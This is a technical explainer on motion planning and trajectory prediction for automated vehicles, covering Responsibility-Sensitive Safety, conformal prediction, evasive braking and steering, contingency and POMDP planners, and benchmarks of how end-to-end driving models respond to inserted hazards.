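Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed the less demanding goal that an automated vehicle should never cause a collision, though others may still hit it. Under their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the vehicle plans for the worst that others might reasonably do, not for everything they could physically do. Like the comparison of intended and expected manoeuvres, these rules rely on a standard of proper driving.

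For following another car, the reasonable worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The car behind may still be accelerating until it responds, and may then brake less hard. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

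If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear and front cars brake at 4 and 8 m/s², then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. While the gap is at least d, there is no collision. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has just enough room to respond and brake to a stop, even in the worst case. It must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified this rule and a similar one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

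The ego vehicle can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, because the ego vehicle might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### What each approach assumes

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that planning for the worst case removes the need to estimate intentions. This is true when the danger is that another car might brake, but to pass an oncoming car, the planner has to assume that its driver will stay in their lane, which amounts to a forecast that gives every other manoeuvre a probability of zero.

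The minimum following distance also depends on assumptions about braking. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the last column shows how many 5 m long cars could use a lane each hour if they all kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40 m | 1,600 |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m | 4,000 |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m | 1,100 |
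| Front car can stop instantly | 65 m | 1,000 |

If worn tyres limit the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², a gap of 40 m is 19 m too short. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer match the car. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* also lists slopes, slippery surfaces and sensor errors as problems the rules do not fully handle. More cautious assumptions would cover more of these cases but slow traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values.

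The required response can also be harsh. If a car merges 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed, the gap is 10 m shorter than required. The ego vehicle then has to brake at 4 m/s² for about half a second, even though such merges almost always end safely. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that these responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

A probabilistic planner would usually continue after such a merge, and that would usually be the right choice. It is weak in the rare case where the driver ahead brakes hard right after merging. If the training data contain few examples of such braking, the network may estimate its probability at one in 100,000 when the true figure is one in 1,000.

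Road-testing whole vehicles does not easily reveal such errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a vehicle causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that the test would have to restart after any software change. A proof replaces this testing for the planner, but the sensors and the assumed braking limits still have to be tested against real data.

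### Calibration and conformal prediction

Developers can make probabilities more trustworthy by calibrating them against what actually happened, but even a simple check needs care. In simulations of junctions, Selvaraj and colleagues' network estimated a range of future positions along each of two axes, and each range was meant to contain a car's true position 80% of the time. The ranges did so 89% of the time on average, so they were too wide when checked individually. However, a car is inside the predicted area only if it is within both ranges, which happens about 80% of the time if the errors along the two axes are independent.

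Many neural networks that forecast trajectories provide no calibrated uncertainty at all, according to *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of planning methods. It describes conformal prediction as a way to add one. The method treats the network as a black box and needs only a set of recorded encounters that were not used in training:

1. The software forecasts each recorded encounter and measures the error, for example the distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds.
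2. It sorts the n errors from smallest to largest.
3. To allow a failure rate of α, it picks the error at place (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up.
4. It draws a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

With 999 recorded encounters and a failure rate of 5%, the radius is the 950th smallest error. If new encounters resemble the recorded ones, the circle will contain the road user's true position at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The planner can then avoid the circle as it would a reachable set. This combines the two approaches by giving the planner a firm boundary derived from data.

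*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over the recorded and new cases together, so it can hold even if the circle fails for every instance of a rare manoeuvre. Suppose 4% of encounters are cut-ins. If the circle contains the true position in 99% of the other encounters but in none of the cut-ins, it still does so in 95% of all encounters. Separate circles for each manoeuvre would help, but developers would need enough recordings of each one, and the software would have to know which manoeuvre was coming.

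A guarantee for one moment also does not cover a whole trajectory. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the risk along a path is at most the sum of the failure rates at each moment. With 30 moments and a failure rate of 1% at each, the bound is 30%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a failure rate of one in 3,000 at each moment, and therefore at least 2,999 recorded encounters. With exactly 2,999, the radius is the largest recorded error, so the method becomes a worst-case rule based on past data. With fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors, and the only circle with a guarantee is infinitely large.

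The condition that new encounters resemble the recorded ones is also easily broken, by driving in a new city or even by the planner itself. If the ego vehicle leaves larger gaps because of its new safety circles, other drivers will cut in more often than they did in the recordings, and the old errors can no longer be used to set the size of the circles.

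## Choosing when and how to evade

Once a collision looks likely enough to act on, the planner can brake, steer or both. It also has to decide when to act, since waiting for more evidence of the other road user's intention leaves less room to respond.

### Braking and steering

Doubling a car's speed v quadruples its braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. It only doubles the distance the car travels along the road while moving sideways by a distance w, which is v·√(2w/s), where s is the sideways acceleration. The table uses assumed values of 8 m/s² for a and 5 m/s² for s.

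| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways | Distance to move 3.5 m (a whole lane) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 9 m | 12 m |
| 15 m/s | 14 m | 13 m | 18 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 18 m | 24 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 27 m | 35 m |

The steering distances don't include straightening up. After moving 2 m to the side, the car is still travelling sideways at 4.5 m/s and needs another 2 m of width to straighten up. If there are only 2 m of free road beside it, it has to start straightening halfway across. At 20 m/s the manoeuvre then takes 25 m, the same distance as stopping.

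Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, compared braking and steering in simulations of a compact car with realistic limits on its steering. Below 30 km/h, braking could start later than steering and still avoid the collision, while above 60 km/h steering could start later. Between those speeds, which one could start later depended on how far the car had to move sideways. The difference was small near the changeover. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car ahead, braking had to start at least 1.09 seconds before impact and steering at least 1.01 seconds before.

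When a pedestrian ran across the road at 8 km/h towards the middle of the car's path, braking prevented the collision at car speeds of up to 40 km/h, but steering did not help at any speed. Both had little time to work because the simulated system did not react to pedestrians until they were within 1 m of the car's side. Esquer and colleagues chose this limit because a pedestrian needs about 1 m to stop, and they did not want the system to react to people who would stop. A runner covers that metre in 0.45 seconds, so reliably inferring earlier that the runner won't stop would give the car much more time.

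Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a car braking at 6 m/s² has √(8² − 6²), or 5.3 m/s², left for steering, and a car braking as hard as it can has none. Braking that starts too late to prevent a collision still makes it less severe, whereas a failed swerve can end in an impact at nearly full speed. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) reports that human drivers mostly brake in emergencies, and suggests that they steer less often because steering also depends on the surrounding traffic.

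### Which side, and whether it will be free

To steer around a road user, the planner has to forecast where they will be when the vehicle passes them. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates the sideways acceleration needed either to widen the present sideways gap or to cross to the other side. A vehicle that must move a further distance g sideways in a time T needs a sideways acceleration of 2g/T².

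Suppose a pedestrian is 1 m to the right of the ego vehicle's centre line and walking left at 1.4 m/s. The vehicle will reach them in one second, and their centres must pass at least 1.5 m apart. If the pedestrian keeps walking, they will be 0.4 m to the left of the line by then, so passing behind them on the right requires a lateral acceleration of 2.2 m/s², and passing in front requires 3.8 m/s². If they see the car and stop, passing on the left requires only 1 m/s², and passing on the right requires 5 m/s². A vehicle that moves 1.1 m to the right to pass behind someone who then stops will hit them with the middle of its bumper. Braking reduces the impact speed whether the pedestrian stops or keeps walking.

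Steering into the next lane requires a forecast for the traffic there as well. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, designed a driver-assistance system that intervenes at the last possible moment. Steering can start later than braking when the speed difference between the two vehicles exceeds

2·a·√(2w/s)

With braking at 9.81 m/s², a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² and a sideways move of 3.6 m, the last chances to brake and to steer coincide at a speed difference of 19.9 m/s. Including the steering delay of 0.1 seconds used elsewhere raises this to 21.9 m/s. Above this speed difference, the last chance to brake comes first, so the system has to decide at that moment whether the next lane will be free at the last chance to steer.

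In the simulations, the ego vehicle was travelling at 100 km/h and approaching a car travelling at 25 km/h. Braking was limited to 5 m/s² to make the last chance to brake, 2.2 seconds into each run, easier to distinguish from the last chance to steer, at 3.4 seconds. In one run, a car in the left lane was travelling at 120 km/h. The system predicted that this car would not be in the way, so it let the last chance to brake pass and steered 1.2 seconds later. In the other run, the car in the left lane was travelling at 150 km/h. There was still room in that lane at 2.2 seconds, but the system predicted that the car would block it by 3.4 seconds, so the system braked immediately.

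Both forecasts assumed constant speed. If the system waits and the lane turns out to be blocked, the ego vehicle can no longer stop in time. Braking at 5 m/s² from that moment, it would hit the slower car at a relative speed of about 51 km/h.

One way to reduce this risk is to brake first and steer only when braking can no longer prevent the collision, a rule that the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes. In a simulation from *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), the gap was 26 m but safe braking needed 42.3 m. The car steered around the obstacle with a sideways acceleration of at most 2.6 m/s², so the swerve was not extreme.

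Another approach is to build a forecast of a neighbouring car's motion into the plan. In *Interaction-Aware Vehicle Motion Planning with Collision Avoidance Constraints in Highway Traffic*, Kim, Kim and Han (2024) planned five-second lane changes ahead of a car 15 m behind in the next lane. The car changing lanes covered 85 m if the other car held its speed, 90 m if it was accelerating and 73 m if it was slowing. These are only three simulations, and the other driver never responded to the lane change.

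### Planning for one future or several

When a forecast has several modes, the planner must decide which ones to plan for. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 14 m from a conflict point with an oncoming car. The car has a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of turning across the ego vehicle's path, and its motion will show which after one second.

The simplest planner uses only the most likely mode, so the ego vehicle keeps going at 10 m/s and after one second is 4 m from the conflict point. If the other car turns, the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point at 22 km/h even if it brakes at 8 m/s². Frequent replanning does not help, because the new information arrives too late.

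A planner could instead look for one trajectory that is safe in both modes, but that would mean braking at 3.6 m/s² to a complete stop for a car that will probably go straight.

A contingency plan has a common first part that later branches according to what the other road user does. In this case the ego vehicle could slow at 2 m/s² for one second, which leaves it 5 m from the conflict point at 8 m/s. If the car turns, the ego vehicle can still stop by braking at 6.4 m/s². If the car goes straight, the ego vehicle accelerates back to 10 m/s and has lost 0.2 seconds. The planner finds such plans by minimising

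J₀(u₀) + Σ p_m·J_m(u₀, u_m)

where u₀ is the common part, u_m is the branch for mode m, p_m is the probability of that mode, and J₀ and J_m are the costs of each part, such as delay and discomfort. Each branch has to avoid a collision in its own mode, however small p_m is.

The length of the common part matters because the planner assumes the intention will be clear by the end of it. If the intention takes 1.5 seconds to become clear instead of one, the ego vehicle that slowed at 2 m/s² is 1.25 m from the conflict point at 7 m/s and can't stop in time. To be able to stop, it would have had to slow at 2.8 m/s² from the start. A longer common part is safer but closer to planning for the worst case throughout. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that contingency planners can become too conservative in complex traffic.

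### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A contingency planner is told when the uncertainty will end. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) works this out from a model of how the evidence will develop. It consists of possible states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for how the state changes and what the sensors will measure. Because the true state is partly hidden, the planner chooses actions according to its belief b, which is a probability for each possible state. The value of a belief is

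V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ·Σ P(o | b, a)·V(b′)]

Here R is the expected immediate reward for action a, o is a possible observation, b′ is the belief updated on o with Bayes' rule, and γ, slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. In the sum, the ego vehicle is assumed to choose the best action given what it has learned by then. An action that leaves more options available or leads to clearer evidence therefore scores higher, without the separate reward for information that Sadigh and colleagues used.

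Suppose a pedestrian may walk on along the pavement or cross, and the ego vehicle has three plans:

| Plan | Total reward if they walk on | Total reward if they cross |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | −1,000 |
| Slow for a second, then decide | 9 | 4 |
| Stop now | 0 | 5 |

If p is the probability of crossing, the expected rewards are 10 − 1,010p for carrying on, 9 − 5p for slowing down and 5p for stopping immediately. Carrying on is best only when p is below 0.1%, and stopping immediately only when p is above 90%. Between those values, the ego vehicle should slow down and wait for more evidence.

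Exact solutions take far too much computation for realistic problems. In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues simplify the problem by treating positions and speeds as known and only the intention as hidden. With 10,000 combinations of positions and speeds and four possible goals, this reduces the belief from 40,000 probabilities to four. They compute the policy in advance, so the vehicle only has to update its belief and look up the best action.

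They compared the POMDP planner with one that also kept a belief about the pedestrian's goal, but acted as if the most likely goal were certain. In one simulation, the pedestrian's two possible paths, along the pavement and over a zebra crossing, were identical for the first five seconds. At that point the two goals were about equally likely, and the second planner held its speed. A second later the pedestrian turned onto the crossing, and the vehicle could neither stop in time nor get past. The POMDP planner accelerated at five seconds, and its vehicle was past the crossing before the pedestrian could reach the vehicle's path.

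Each row in the table gives results for 4,500 simulated runs per planner. An accident means the vehicle and pedestrian came within a set distance of each other. Noise affected the vehicle's motion at the zebra crossing and the pedestrian's motion elsewhere.

| Setting | Noise | Likeliest goal: accidents | Likeliest goal: time | POMDP: accidents | POMDP: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | none | 4.8% | 14.8 s | 0% | 14.7 s |
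| Zebra crossing | high | 2.8% | 17.0 s | 2.1% | 16.8 s |
| Lane without a crossing | none | 2.5% | 7.6 s | 0.3% | 7.7 s |
| Lane without a crossing | medium | 6.1% | 8.6 s | 5.9% | 8.6 s |
| Narrow lane between buildings | high | 4.0% | 18.4 s | 3.2% | 21.9 s |

The advantage is large when people move exactly as the model predicts and much smaller when they don't. The difference between 6.1% and 5.9% could easily be due to chance, and in the last row the POMDP vehicle took 19% longer. Real pedestrians are presumably closer to the noisy cases.

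Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also simulated a junction where the other driver might be distracted, oblivious, impatient or opportunistic. The impatient and opportunistic drivers sped up when the ego vehicle slowed down. The POMDP planner did almost as well as one that knew the driver's type in advance, while planners that assumed the wrong type usually did badly.

In the later *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance*, Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues (2013) modelled a university courtyard. Over about 4,500 runs, the planner using the most likely goal had an accident rate of 4.4% and an average time of 9.4 seconds, while the POMDP planner had an accident rate of 3.4% and an average time of 9.6 seconds. They also drove an automated golf cart over a busy campus crossing. It handled several pedestrians by solving a separate problem for each and taking the safest of the recommended actions.

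The golf cart's top speed of 2 m/s hides some difficulties. The cart took an average of 0.46 seconds to detect a pedestrian reliably. It moves less than a metre in that time, but a car at 50 km/h moves 6.4 m. The planner also needed a list of the pedestrians' possible goals and assumed that nobody would change their mind.

### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle that takes the safest action for each person separately can end up unable to move. If people stand 3 m apart and each could walk at 1.4 m/s in any direction, their reachable sets start to touch after 1.1 seconds, and a planner that avoids all of these sets has no way through. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path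 normally exists.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect forecasts for each person would not be enough. Suppose a 5 m long ego vehicle has to merge into a slow queue of cars 8 m apart, and its planner requires 5 m of clear road at each end, so it needs a 15 m gap. A perfect forecast of what the other drivers would do without the ego vehicle shows 8 m gaps indefinitely. But if one driver sees it trying to merge and slows by 1 m/s, a 15 m gap opens in seven seconds. The planner can find this solution only if its forecast includes how others will respond to the ego vehicle.

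Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, forecast the robot and the people together. They started with a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot, then multiplied these by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α·exp(−d/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The factor is close to one when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they touch. This makes futures in which two people each step slightly aside more likely than futures in which someone walks into the robot. The software finds the most likely joint future, moves the robot through the first step of its part, and repeats the calculation.

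They tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs over about three months in which a robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. A planner that forecast each person's motion independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint model. With nearly one person per square metre, the joint model performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

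A human operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout and probably influenced the crowd. People in dense crowds also hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Freezing can also leave someone else to avoid the collision. In a head-on encounter in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a robot using a worst-case planner stopped almost immediately, and the human did most of the avoiding. When the robot used the paper's own method, which assumes cooperation, both moved aside.

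Other road users may not cooperate as expected. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) notes that people and robots cooperate only by watching each other, and that existing methods lack a rigorous model of how this works. A contingency plan limits the damage if cooperation never comes. For example, the ego vehicle can signal and move towards the edge of its lane, then merge only if the driver behind begins to slow. *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, by Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, uses a POMDP for a similar problem, in which neither the vehicle nor the pedestrian has clear priority and the vehicle's movements also have to communicate its intention.

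### Two planners with the same forecasts

How much a better forecast helps depends on the planner that uses it. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Closing the Loop* with a closed-loop test, scoring how a simulated vehicle drove when its planner used the forecasts. They chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from recorded traffic, in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach a conflict point within three seconds of each other. The scenes included merges, lane changes, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

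One planner used only the most probable forecast trajectory for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, built a tree of driving corridors and kept the first part of all its plans identical. The forecasts came from Motion Transformer, Wayformer and a smaller network called Autobot, from reduced versions of all three, and from simple physics. To set an upper limit, the researchers also gave the planner the recorded future as a perfect forecast. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

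| Forecasts | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Score | Collisions, contingency planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6 (12%) | 0.746 | 1 (2%) | 0.881 |
| Motion Transformer | 6 (12%) | 0.697 | 4 (8%) | 0.818 |
| Motion Transformer, 86% smaller | 8 (16%) | 0.697 | 1 (2%) | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 7 (14%) | 0.654 | 3 (6%) | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, 74% smaller | 5 (10%) | 0.693 | 2 (4%) | 0.836 |
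| Autobot | 7 (14%) | 0.585 | 4 (8%) | 0.790 |
| Autobot, 50% smaller | 7 (14%) | 0.580 | 2 (4%) | 0.805 |
| Physics only | 9 (18%) | 0.697 | 2 (4%) | 0.748 |

The single-forecast planner still collided in six scenes when it knew exactly what everyone would do, so prediction errors cannot explain all of its collisions. The contingency planner collided in one scene under the same condition. A perfect forecast contains only one future, which leaves nothing to hedge against, so this improvement must come from something else, such as the way the planner searches for free corridors. It also drove more slowly, at an average of 8.6 m/s compared with 9.2 m/s. The experiment shows that the contingency planner was safer, but not how much of that came from planning for several modes.

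The contingency planner's 2% collision rate is one collision in 50 scenes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. The comparison between the planners is firmer, because the contingency planner had fewer collisions with every set of forecasts, 19 in total compared with 55. The comparison between large and small networks is much weaker. The contingency planner did no worse with 86% of Motion Transformer's parameters removed, but the difference between four collisions with the larger network and one with the smaller is too small to show that the smaller network is better.

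The other road users also replayed their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did. No driver braked in response to it, so a planner that relied on others to make room would have gained nothing. This kept the comparison between forecasters fair, but it left out the responses that solve the freezing problem.

The single-forecast planner seemed to work better with stable forecasts. Autobot's forecasts shifted about twice as much from one moment to the next as Motion Transformer's, and the planner had its lowest scores with the two versions of Autobot. The contingency planner was less sensitive to such shifts because it already had plans for several modes.

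### Slow predictors and traffic that reacts

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran closed-loop tests in which other road users reacted to the ego vehicle. They tested eight predictors in a simulator of crowded streets, with 50 scenarios for each. One planner used reciprocal velocity obstacles and the other used a POMDP. The driving score was the average of safety, speed and smoothness, where safety depended on how often the ego vehicle came within 1 m of someone.

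A predictor's average error on recorded data did not reliably indicate how well the vehicle would drive with it. With the POMDP planner, the vehicle even appeared to drive slightly better when the predictor had larger errors, though Tran and colleagues dismissed this result as statistically unconvincing. Errors measured during the simulated driving indicated driving performance much better. They attribute most of the mismatch, 77% for the first planner and 70% for the second, to the "dynamics gap", which arises because changing the predictor changes how the ego vehicle drives and how other road users react, so the predictor has to forecast movements that were never in the recording.

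Planning speed explained much of the rest. The table shows the POMDP planner's driving scores when the simulation ran in real time, and when it ran at a tenth or a thirtieth of real speed to give the planner more time to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
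| LSTM (a simple neural network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a transformer) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar past trajectories) | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

A POMDP planner compares many possible futures before each decision and needs new predictions for each one. In 33 milliseconds, it can call a 1 ms predictor about 30 times but a 24 ms predictor only once. In real time, the simplest physics-based predictors therefore beat every neural network. With more time, the networks nearly caught up, but the constant-acceleration predictor still scored highest. The test may partly explain this, because its routes were only 50 m long and its traffic was dense, conditions that favour short forecasts. A slow network would also be much less of a handicap for a planner that needs only one forecast per decision.

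Unlike Bouzidi and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between stable forecasts and good driving. The two studies used different planners and predictors, and the link Bouzidi and colleagues found depended heavily on Autobot.

### Training on the consequences of errors

A network trained only on recordings is never trained on the results of its own mistakes. If it steers the ego vehicle 20 cm off the recorded path, its next input is a situation the human driver was never in, and the errors can build up. Yadav and Meisen tried to correct this by training in a closed loop. Their network forecasts the ego vehicle's own trajectory. During training, the software simulates the vehicle following that forecast for two seconds, then trains the network to return the vehicle from its new position to the human driver's path. Some of the simulated road users react to the ego vehicle,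 and the others repeat their recorded motion.

They tested the network over six seconds of simulated driving and varied how often it replanned. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision on the general nuScenes dataset and at a busy junction in Frankfurt.

| New plan every | nuScenes, ordinary training | nuScenes, closed-loop training | Frankfurt, ordinary training | Frankfurt, closed-loop training |
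|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

The largest reductions, 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% in Frankfurt, came when the network made a new plan every second. In Frankfurt, most of that gain came from undoing harm that replanning had caused. The ordinary network did best there when it followed one plan for six seconds without updating it, and closed-loop training improved on that result by only 8%. On nuScenes, the best result with closed-loop training was about 20% better than the best without it.

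In this test, the other road users replayed their recorded motion, in which they had already avoided the human driver's car. An ego vehicle that stayed close to that car's path was therefore usually safe, even if it followed one plan blindly, which would be a poor policy on a real road. Training with reactive road users cut collisions in the first second by more than 23% compared with training on replayed traffic alone. Over the last two seconds, training on replayed traffic gave better results, possibly because the simulated drivers had become too passive by then and the ego vehicle no longer met anyone who would not give way.

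## Driving models without a separate prediction step

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain of detection, tracking, prediction and planning with a single network that turns camera images into a trajectory for the ego vehicle. It doesn't have to forecast other road users' trajectories, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether it considers their intentions.

### From camera images to a trajectory

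The network divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Layers of attention relate these lists to one another, to the ego vehicle's recent speed and to its route. The output is a series of positions ŷ_t, for example one every half-second for the next four seconds. Developers usually train the network to imitate recorded human driving by reducing

loss = Σ_t ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖²

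where y_t is the position the human driver reached at time t. Another program converts the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. A low loss does not guarantee smooth driving. As Kim and Kong (2026) explain in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consecutive trajectories can differ sharply in direction or speed even when the average error is small.

A vision-language-action model is built on a network that already handles images and text on many subjects besides traffic. *MiMo-Embodied* (Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team, 2025) describes the usual parts of such a network: an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers then add a way to output a trajectory, either as text or through a separate network called an action head. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 first writes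 a short piece of reasoning, such as an instruction to slow down for a pedestrian. Its action head then refines random noise step by step into a 6.4-second trajectory.

A world-action model starts from a video generator. Some generate video of the next few seconds along with the trajectory. Others, such as SimWAM, predict video only during training, which saves time when driving.

### Where knowledge of intentions could reside

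A forecast is easiest to find in generated video, where a frame from two seconds ahead may show an oncoming car already turning. Written reasoning can also include what another driver is about to do, and Xiaomi's team trained its model to answer questions about how other road users will behave. But neither the video nor the reasoning necessarily matches the trajectory the model outputs.

Most of the information is in the network's internal features, which people can't read directly. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the features of a finished network. They divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 cells and estimated the probability that a neighbouring car would be in each cell one to four seconds later. Each cell has its own weights for turning the car's features into a score,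 and the scores are converted to probabilities as in the lane-change classifiers. The probes predicted neighbours' positions better from the features than from the raw input, so the networks had learned something about where other cars would go. But before collisions, the signal near the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second.

Jeon and colleagues then changed the forecasts inside the networks by adding the weights for a chosen cell to a neighbour's features. The ego vehicle's plan, which they also decoded with a probe, changed in 113 of 181 cases. Planning therefore often depends on something like an internal forecast. These networks received positions and maps, so the result may not hold for networks that start from camera images.

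### The dispute over explicit forecasts

The main argument for end-to-end models is that a separate prediction step discards information. A tracker might reduce a pedestrian to a position, a heading and a speed, and the planner then can't recover that they were looking at a phone. End-to-end models are also trained for the right goal, because they are penalised only for errors in their own driving. A forecaster trained on average error is penalised equally for a 1 m mistake about a car driving away and one about a car cutting in. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) adds that the computation needed for prediction grows considerably with the number of road users.

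The case for explicit forecasts is that people can inspect them, score them against what happened and check them against rules. If a vehicle with a forecaster hits a turning car, engineers can see whether the forecaster missed the turn or the vehicle failed to brake despite a correct forecast. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, 2026) describe end-to-end models as still largely opaque. They trained a second network to break a driving model's internal activity into simpler features, and using these features reduced the driving model's errors in choosing a trajectory by 3.44%.

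Several teams have tested driving systems with the prediction part removed or replaced. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), replacing learned forecasts with an assumption of constant speed and turn rate increased both planning errors and collisions. *ProDrive* (2026) reports that an end-to-end planner became less safe and made less progress without its model of how the scene would develop. *MAP* (2025) found that removing some modules from an existing end-to-end system made little difference, but suggests that its own model collides more because it lacks tracking and motion prediction.

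These experiments support some form of prediction, but they do not settle the dispute. Removing the forecast from a system built around it will usually make that system worse, which is weak evidence about systems designed to work without one. The results also do not show whether the forecast has to be explicit.

A more direct test is to put a hazard in front of an end-to-end model and see whether its plan changes.

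### Pedestrians and cars inserted into real scenes

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, published in November, ran this test on four vision-language-action models and two world-action models. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA. Into each scene they separately inserted a standing pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s and a stationary car. The procedure was as follows:

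1. The software finds where the front bumper of the recorded vehicle was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, and places the object there. The crossing pedestrian walks towards that point and reaches it at the same time as the vehicle.
2. It renders the object into every camera view and past frame that should show it, and changes no pixels except those of the object and its shadow.
3. The model plans once from the original images and once from the edited ones.
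4. The software scores the first four seconds of both plans against the inserted object. The difference in the share of safe plans is the effect of seeing it.

The vehicles travelled at 5 to 40 km/h. A vehicle at speed v that would reach the object in τ seconds must brake at v/(2τ) to stop in time. At 40 km/h, this is 11.1 m/s² with half a second of warning, more than ordinary brakes can achieve, but only 2.8 m/s² with two seconds. For objects two seconds ahead, the table shows how many percentage points higher the share of safe plans was when the model could see the object than when it could not.

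| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA scenes | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA scenes | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
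| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes, where 62% of the plans were still unsafe. The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM, where the cameras and frame timing differed from those in their training. With half a second of warning, no model gained even one percentage point. Excluding collisions that hard braking could not prevent barely changed the results.

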